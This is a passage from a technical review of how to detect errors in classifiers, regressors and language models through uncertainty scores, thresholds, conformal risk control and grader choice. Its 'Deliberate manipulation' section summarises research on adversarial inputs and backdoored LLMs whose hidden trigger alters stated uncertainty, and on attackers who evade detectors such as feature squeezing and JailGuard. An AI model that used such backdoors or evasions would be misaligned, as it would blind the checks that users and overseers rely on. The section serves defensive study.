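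There is less evidence on models from competing developers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models were wrong on six of them. GPT-4.1 and Claude sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence. However, with only 12 shared wrong answers, the excess over chance was not statistically significant.

Before paying for a second model, a builder can measure how often it gives the same wrong answers as the first. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this. Each model answers every question five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models. The measure is the number of pairs in which both answers are wrong and identical. The most useful comparison model is one that, on a tuning set, is reasonably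 accurate and has few such pairs with the model under test.

### Questions with several right answers

Draws can also disagree when none of them is wrong. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" One valid answer is 256, the total, and another is 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. If a model gives each answer half the time, half of all pairs of draws will disagree. The same is true if it gives a right answer and a wrong one equally often, so comparing the draws can't distinguish the two cases.

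*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proves a result about the harmless case. If every reading of a question has one certain answer, and no two readings share an answer, the entropy of the answers equals the entropy of the readings. All the disagreement then comes from the question. More generally, the part due to ambiguity is

entropy of all answers − average entropy of the answers within each reading.

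This has the same form as Rao's split between and within populations. A builder can use it by writing out the possible readings of a question and sampling answers to each. If the Pac-Man answers agree once the question specifies which levels to count, the original disagreement was harmless. Remaining disagreement within a reading is still a reason for doubt. Listing the readings and judging how likely each is are the difficult steps.

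Ambiguity can also hide errors. If every draw answers as if the question were about the total number of levels, the draws agree, and a user who meant the other number gets an unhelpful answer that isn't flagged.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested how much error detection improves when the detector has information about which questions are ambiguous. They sampled ten answers per question, computed six uncertainty scores, and trained a small network to predict errors from one score or all six. They then trained separate networks for ambiguous and unambiguous questions and combined these networks using either the true ambiguity label or a predicted probability of ambiguity. The table gives the prediction–rejection ratio for Qwen3 14B (higher is better).

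| Dataset and score | No ambiguity signal | True label | Predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| AmbigQA, all six scores | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA, mutual information | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |
| TriviaQA, all six scores | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

Mutual information here measures how much the model's next answer changes when it is shown its earlier ones. On TriviaQA, adding the true ambiguity label slightly lowered this score's result, while adding predicted ambiguity almost tripled it. Knowing which questions are ambiguous can't explain the increase, so the ambiguity predictor probably had access to other information about uncertainty, which then reached the error detector. Once the detector had all six scores, the ambiguity signal added between 0.008 and 0.016.

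Staliūnaitė and colleagues also chose their settings using the same data as most of their reported results, so the figures may be optimistic. Their finding that uncertainty scores predict errors less well on ambiguous questions seems more secure than the size of the improvement. They cite 2025 work by Tomov and colleagues in which the performance of such scores fell to nearly random on ambiguous questions.

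Detecting ambiguity is difficult. The ambiguity predictor had an AUROC of about 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA, and for a Llama model, semantic entropy alone reached only 0.54 on AmbigQA. It would also be unsafe to excuse all disagreement on ambiguous questions, because the answers may still be wrong. Qwen3 14B was right on 49.7% of the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, even though the scoring accepted any valid answer, and on 54.8% of the others.

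Comparing answers across models doesn't remove the problem, because each model may prefer a different valid answer. Hamidieh and colleagues found their gap most informative on tasks where models word the single right answer similarly but make different mistakes. For an ambiguous question, asking the user what they meant may be better than abstaining. *CLAIM* (2026) samples answers from several models, clusters them by meaning and uses the entropy of the clusters to decide when to ask.

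### After the conditions change

A threshold fitted on one population of inputs can fail on another, even if the detector is unchanged. For example, REL-U's weights carried over only partly from clean to corrupted images. Scores can also shift when the builder changes the model or its settings. Liu's results for Qwen3-14B, with letter-pair clusters, show how far average semantic entropy can shift.

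| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| base model to instruction-trained version | 2.16 | 0.83 |
| temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| answer limit from 40 to 200 tokens | 0.68 | 1.93 |

A threshold of 1 would be above the average score for short answers and far below the average for long ones. The builder would have to choose a new threshold when the answer length changed, even if the questions and the model stayed the same.

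Sometimes the ranking changes too, and then a new threshold isn't enough. Liu found that token entropy had an AUROC of up to 0.72 on arithmetic but only 0.52 on TruthfulQA with one set of labels. Within TruthfulQA, it reached 0.66 in half of the subject categories and 0.40 in the other half, where wrong answers tended to have lower entropy than correct ones. Each half contained fewer than 170 answers, so these figures are uncertain. Even so, a detector tuned on questions from the first half could do worse than chance on the second.

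Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that recalibration on the original data fell short when the test data shifted away from the training data. Methods that average over several models held up better.

In regression, the relationship between inputs and true values can change while the inputs stay the same. For the house priced at 300,000, the estimator gave a 23% chance of an error above 25,000. Suppose all prices then rise by 10%, which takes the true mean from 305,000 to 335,500 and the true standard deviation from 20,000 to 22,000. The chance of a bad prediction is now 69%. The estimator still draws from the old distribution, so the detector's score doesn't change.

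Monitoring the scores on unlabelled inputs would catch the shift in semantic entropy, but only new true values can reveal a change like the rise in house prices. A builder therefore needs to label new examples regularly, and to label more whenever the model, the prompt, the sampling settings or the source of inputs changes.

### Deliberate manipulation

An adversary may want to lower an uncertainty score so that a wrong output passes, or raise it so that the system rejects good outputs and overloads the people who check them. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) showed that both are possible. Very small changes to images made classifiers more confident in their wrong predictions than in their right ones. The predictions stayed the same, so an accuracy test would have shown nothing unusual. The attack worked against uncertainty estimates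 based on the top probability, ensembles and dropout. Disagreement between a classifier's draws depends on the same probabilities as the top-probability estimate, so it offers no independent protection.

Language models are vulnerable too. In *Uncertainty Is Fragile* (2024), Zeng, Jin and colleagues tampered with models so that a hidden signal in the input changed their stated uncertainty on multiple-choice questions without changing the top answer. Ordinary test questions would not contain the signal, so a builder who uses a model from an untrusted source can't rely on good test results.

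Repeated draws on one input are a poor way to spot a hostile input, because an attack that works reliably produces consistent outputs. It is more promising to compare outputs across slightly altered versions of the input, since many hostile inputs stop working after small changes. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2018) compared a classifier's predictions for an image and for simplified copies of it. Large differences identified hostile images with few false alarms.

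*JailGuard* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to language models by creating several variants of a prompt and flagging the prompt if the responses diverge. It classified about 86% of text inputs and 83% of image inputs correctly. Because the variants are different inputs, the screen needs its own threshold for divergence. Harmless prompts can also trigger it, for example when changing one digit changes the right answer.

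These results come mostly from tests in which the attacker did not try to evade the detector. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that an attacker who knew about feature squeezing could get past it with only slightly altered images. A builder who expects hostile users should have testers attack the complete system with full knowledge of the detector.

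## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

A score only ranks inputs, so a builder still has to choose a threshold and test the result. The order of the steps matters:

1. Write down what counts as a bad output, including the tolerance for a regressor or the grading rules for written answers.
2. Split the labelled examples into one part for learning h, one for choosing the threshold and one for testing. Related examples, such as scans of the same patient, belong in the same part.
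3. Fit h and all other settings, such as the temperature, on the first part.
4. Choose the threshold on the second part.
5. Run the finished detector once on the third part, alongside the simpler scores it has to beat.
6. Keep checking a random sample of outputs after deployment.

Steps 3 and 4 need separate parts of the tuning set because a learned h usually separates its training examples better than new ones. A threshold chosen on those training examples would let through more errors than expected. If there are too few labels to split three ways, the builder can use a fixed h, such as the one used in the Gini index, and save the labels for the threshold and the test.

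### Choosing the threshold

The simplest way to set the threshold γ is by how many outputs a team can check. If it can check 500 of 10,000 outputs a day, it can set γ at the score that 5% of recent outputs exceeded. This requires no labels, but assumes that future inputs will resemble recent ones.

A budget for false alarms requires labelled good examples. With 1,000 of them and a limit of 5%, the builder sorts their scores and uses the 951st smallest as the threshold γ. A new good input then has at most a 5% chance of scoring above γ if it is exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that every order of the 1,001 examples is equally likely. Neither budget limits the number of missed errors.

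Many applications need a limit on errors among the accepted outputs instead. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk as the average loss on those inputs. If the loss is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate among accepted outputs.

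A builder can calculate this rate for several thresholds and choose the one with the highest coverage that meets the limit, but must allow for chance. Suppose a threshold accepts 500 labelled examples, two of them wrong. The observed error rate is 0.4%, but the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is 1.3%. If the builder picked this threshold from 20 candidates, the bounds for all 20 have to hold at once. Dividing the 5% chance of failure by 20 achieves this and raises the bound to 2.0%. The calculation assumes that the labelled and future examples are independent draws from the same distribution. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) makes the same assumption for its own guarantee over a grid of thresholds.

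Conformal risk control, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, assumes only exchangeability. As *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains, it limits the expected value of any bounded loss that changes in only one direction as the threshold moves. Here the loss is 1 if the detector accepts a wrong output and 0 otherwise, so lowering γ can never increase it. With n labelled examples and a limit α, the builder chooses the highest γ for which

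(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where k is the number of labelled examples that are wrong but accepted. For 1,000 examples and a limit of 1%, k can be at most 9. With fewer than 99 examples, no threshold can meet a 1% limit, so the detector has to reject everything.

This limits the chance that an input is both accepted and wrong, which can be much lower than the error rate among accepted outputs. If a detector accepts only one input in ten, it can meet the 1% limit even though 10% of the accepted outputs are wrong. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, offer guarantees for both quantities. They recommend limiting the chance of being both accepted and wrong when total harm must stay within a fixed limit. Over 10,000 inputs, a 1% limit allows an average of 100 accepted errors. They recommend limiting the error rate among accepted outputs when only low-risk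 cases should be accepted.

The method gives each new input a non-negative number e such that the average of L·e is at most 1, where L is the unknown loss, between 0 and 1. If the detector accepts only inputs with e ≥ 1/α, the loss it incurs on an input is never more than α·L·e, so its average loss is at most α. Limiting the error rate among accepted outputs requires deciding on a batch of m inputs together. The detector can accept any k inputs whose values of e are all at least m/(αk). Each accepted input's loss divided by k is then at most α·L·e/m, and these terms add up to at most α on average.

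The guarantees hold even for a useless score, but the detector would then have to reject almost everything. They require exchangeable data and a score trained without the examples used to set the threshold. Bai and Jin extend their method to cases where the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and true answers does not. A rise in house prices would change that relationship, so the extension would not cover it.

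### Base rates

On the naval dataset, DV-D with SQR flagged an average of 11% of the good inputs when it caught 90% of the bad ones. The table applies these rates to 10,000 inputs, of which 2.6% are bad.

| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 234 | 1,071 | 1,305 |
| Accepted | 26 | 8,669 | 8,695 |
| Total | 260 | 9,740 | 10,000 |

Only 18% of the flagged outputs are bad, because good inputs are much more common than bad ones. The detector still reduces the error rate among accepted outputs from 2.6% to 0.3%. If the share of bad inputs rose to 20% and the two detection rates stayed the same, 67% of the flagged outputs would be bad, but 2.7% of the accepted outputs would be wrong, slightly more than the 2.6% in the original case without a detector.

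Altieri and colleagues' definition of the false positive rate could also mean the share of flags that are false alarms, which would give about 29 false alarms instead of 1,071. Their results for another dataset, kin8nm, rule out this reading. There, 4.2% of inputs were bad, the reported rate was 48% and the AUROC was 78.6%. If 48% of the flags had been false, the detector would have caught 90% of the bad inputs while flagging less than 4% of the good ones, and its AUROC would have been above 86%.

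The false positive rate on naval also had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across the ten runs. A rate one standard deviation lower or higher would change the total number of flags to about 820 or 1,790.

### Risk–coverage curves

The naval detector's AUROC is 96.7%, but more than four in five of its flags are false alarms. AUROC doesn't depend on how common bad inputs are, and it averages over thresholds that may never be used. A risk–coverage curve is more informative for choosing a threshold. It plots the error rate among accepted outputs against the share accepted.

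Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong. Detector A scores 60 of the wrong outputs above all the right ones and ranks the other 940 at random. Detector B scores 540 of the right outputs below all the wrong ones and ranks the other 460 at random. Both have an AUROC of 0.8.

| Share accepted | Error rate, detector A | Error rate, detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
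| 90% | 4.3% | 8.7% |
| 70% | 4.3% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 4.3% | 0.0% |

A service that has to answer 90% of requests should use detector A. A service that must keep its error rate below 1% has to use detector B, which can accept about 57% of outputs.

With only a few samples per prompt, the curve has few points. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, draw five answers to each prompt, return the most common one if the entropy of the answers is below a threshold, and abstain otherwise. Five answers can split into groups of matching answers in only seven ways, from all the same to all different, so the entropy has only seven possible values. There may be no threshold that gives the coverage a builder wants. Even the strictest useful threshold accepts every unanimous answer.

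### How many errors a test needs

How precisely a test measures AUROC depends mostly on how many inputs are in the rarer group, usually the bad ones. For an AUROC near 0.8 and plenty of good inputs, a standard approximation gives a 95% margin of about ±0.17 with 10 bad inputs, ±0.10 with 30 and ±0.05 with 100. Arana and colleagues used 130 prompts per model, and GPT-4o got few of them wrong. The 95% interval for the detector's AUROC on GPT-4o ran from 0.514 to 0.768, so the detector could be anywhere from almost useless to fairly good.

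*Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) has the opposite imbalance, with mostly wrong answers. Two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, answered 200 trivia questions each and got only 12 and 5 right, respectively. On Llama, a simple comparison of shared words had the highest AUROC, at 0.836, and semantic entropy had 0.691. On Qwen, semantic entropy was highest at 0.892, and word comparison had 0.873. The confidence intervals were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide, so the apparent change in ranking could be due to chance.

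The naval test sets contained about 1,190 examples each, of which about 31 were bad. If a detector with a threshold fixed in advance caught 28 of those 31, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 75% to 97%. Estimating a catch rate near 90% to within 5 points takes about 140 bad inputs, which means labelling roughly 5,400 random inputs if 2.6% are bad. Even if a sample of 300 accepted outputs contains no errors, the true error rate could still be 1%.

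Testing many versions of a detector and reporting the best result also adds bias. If ten detectors are equally good and their AUROC estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.05, the highest estimate will be about 0.08 too high on average.

Small error counts also make it hard to notice a decline after deployment. With an error rate of 0.3%, a check of 500 accepted outputs finds 1.5 errors on average. If the rate tripled, the same check would find 4.5 on average, an increase that could easily be chance. A check of 3,000 outputs would find 9 before the change and 27 after.

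### What a learned comparison function has to beat

A learned h adds labels, code and settings, so it has to do better than four simpler detectors on the same test inputs:

- The top probability is the natural score for a classifier, and no learned h can improve on it if the probabilities are accurate.
- The Gini index isolates the effect of REL-U's learned weights if both use the same temperature.
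- The estimated probability that an error exceeds the tolerance is the equivalent test for a regressor. It should use the same estimated distribution as the learned h.
- An ordinary classifier, such as a logistic regression, can learn from the same labels and inputs. If it does as well, there is little reason to compare pairs of draws.

All the detectors should get the same amount of tuning, because choosing a temperature can matter more than learning h, as the results for REL-U showed.

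For language models, the comparison should also include perplexity, the length of the answer and the number of words the samples share. Training a detector on labelled errors can help a great deal, depending on the task. In the OpenHalDet benchmark by Li, Fang and colleagues, SAPLMA, which is trained this way, had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93 on a tool-use task, while no version of SelfCheckGPT exceeded 0.79. On summaries, SAPLMA did better than the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT for three of the four models but much worse for the fourth.

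A baseline also has to differ from the method under test. Arana and colleagues found that the entropy of exact answers detected errors about as well as semantic entropy. But their version of semantic entropy also grouped answers by exact match, so similar results were almost guaranteed.

### Grading written answers

Researchers often can't check thousands of written answers by hand, so they use an automatic grader. Many use ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, and count the answer as correct if it scores above a cut-off such as 0.3. Others ask a second language model to judge. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared the two graders on the same detectors. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral 7B on NQ-Open. The detector eRank measures how many dimensions the model's internal representations effectively use.

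| Detector | Graded by ROUGE | Graded by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy moved from fourth place to first. The paper reports a 45.9% drop in AUROC for perplexity, but that figure divides the difference by the lower value. Relative to the original AUROC, the drop is 31%. The effect varies between models. On Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity's AUROC fell only from 0.709 to 0.700.

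Three people then checked 200 of Mistral's answers. The language model's grades agreed with theirs much better than ROUGE's did (agreement scores of 0.72 and 0.14). The gap is probably larger than usual because the researchers deliberately included many answers that the language model and ROUGE graded differently.

Changing the grader can also change the apparent error rate. When Liu switched from a word-overlap grader to a small language model, the share of answers marked correct rose from 25.9% to 54.6%, partly because the first grader had marked 36.5% of them ambiguous. The AUROC of token entropy rose only from 0.571 to 0.599. A builder who sets a limit on accepted errors therefore needs accurate labels even if the AUROC seems stable.

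Random grading mistakes are the less harmful kind. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that if each label is wrong with probability p, regardless of the example, then

measured AUROC = (1 − 2p) · true AUROC + p.

When a test set has equal numbers of right and wrong answers and 10% of its labels are wrong, AUROCs of 0.8 and 0.7 fall on average to 0.74 and 0.66, so their order stays the same. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) derives the same change. AUROC falls much more when bad outputs are rare. If 2.6% of outputs are bad and 5% of labels are wrong, about two-thirds of the outputs labelled bad are actually good, and an AUROC of 0.9 falls to 0.63.

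Grading mistakes that depend on the detector's score can change how detectors rank. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested eight detectors with seven graders and found that answer length was one cause of this dependence. The probability of a whole answer shrinks with every added word, so a detector based on it treats long answers as uncertain. The common form of ROUGE also tends to mark long answers as wrong, so the detector appears to predict errors when it is partly predicting the grader's bias. Length alone, used as a detector, did well against the other detectors under graders based on words or embeddings, but came last when language models did the grading.

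Other results suggest that length can be a real sign of error. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.713 when a language model graded the answers, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.694 for EigenScore. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found that, on one dataset, the rate of false content rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of answers to 0.85 in the longest. However, it found no recurring link between length and the detectors' scores, and its comparison of detectors was stable across graders. A builder can test for a length effect by calculating the AUROC separately within groups of answers of similar length.

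Poor graders can also make a bad detector look good. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), the worst of seven detectors ranked between second and fourth when the grader was unreliable. A researcher could improve a detector's ranking by picking a favourable grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that one simple score, based on the least likely word in an answer, was among the top three in 12.5% of cases with their reference graders and in 50% with the most favourable ones.

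They recommend calculating the AUROC separately for several graders and averaging the results. Using four graders instead of one roughly halved the standard deviation of the estimate. They also suggest using tasks whose answers can be checked exactly, such as by running code against tests. Santilli and colleagues advise comparing any language model grader with human judgments before using it, and warn against using the same model as both grader and part of the detector.

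### Choosing a method

The best method to start with depends on what the builder can see of the model, how many labels they can collect, and how many times they can run the model. Methods that run without labels still need some for testing.

| What the builder has | Start with | Then try |
|---|---|---|
| a classifier's probabilities, no labels | top probability, with a budget for flags | Gini index |
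| a classifier's probabilities and a tuning set | top probability after recalibration | REL-U |
| a regressor and labelled examples | estimated probability of a bad error, from several estimators | conformal correction, then DV-Y or DV-D |
| a language model's token probabilities, budget for one answer | perplexity | asking the model whether its answer is false |
| only text, budget for several answers | share of pairs that differ, after extracting the final answer | graded differences in meaning, or answers from other models |
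| a model's internal states and thousands of labels | a classifier trained to predict errors | adding disagreement between draws as an input |
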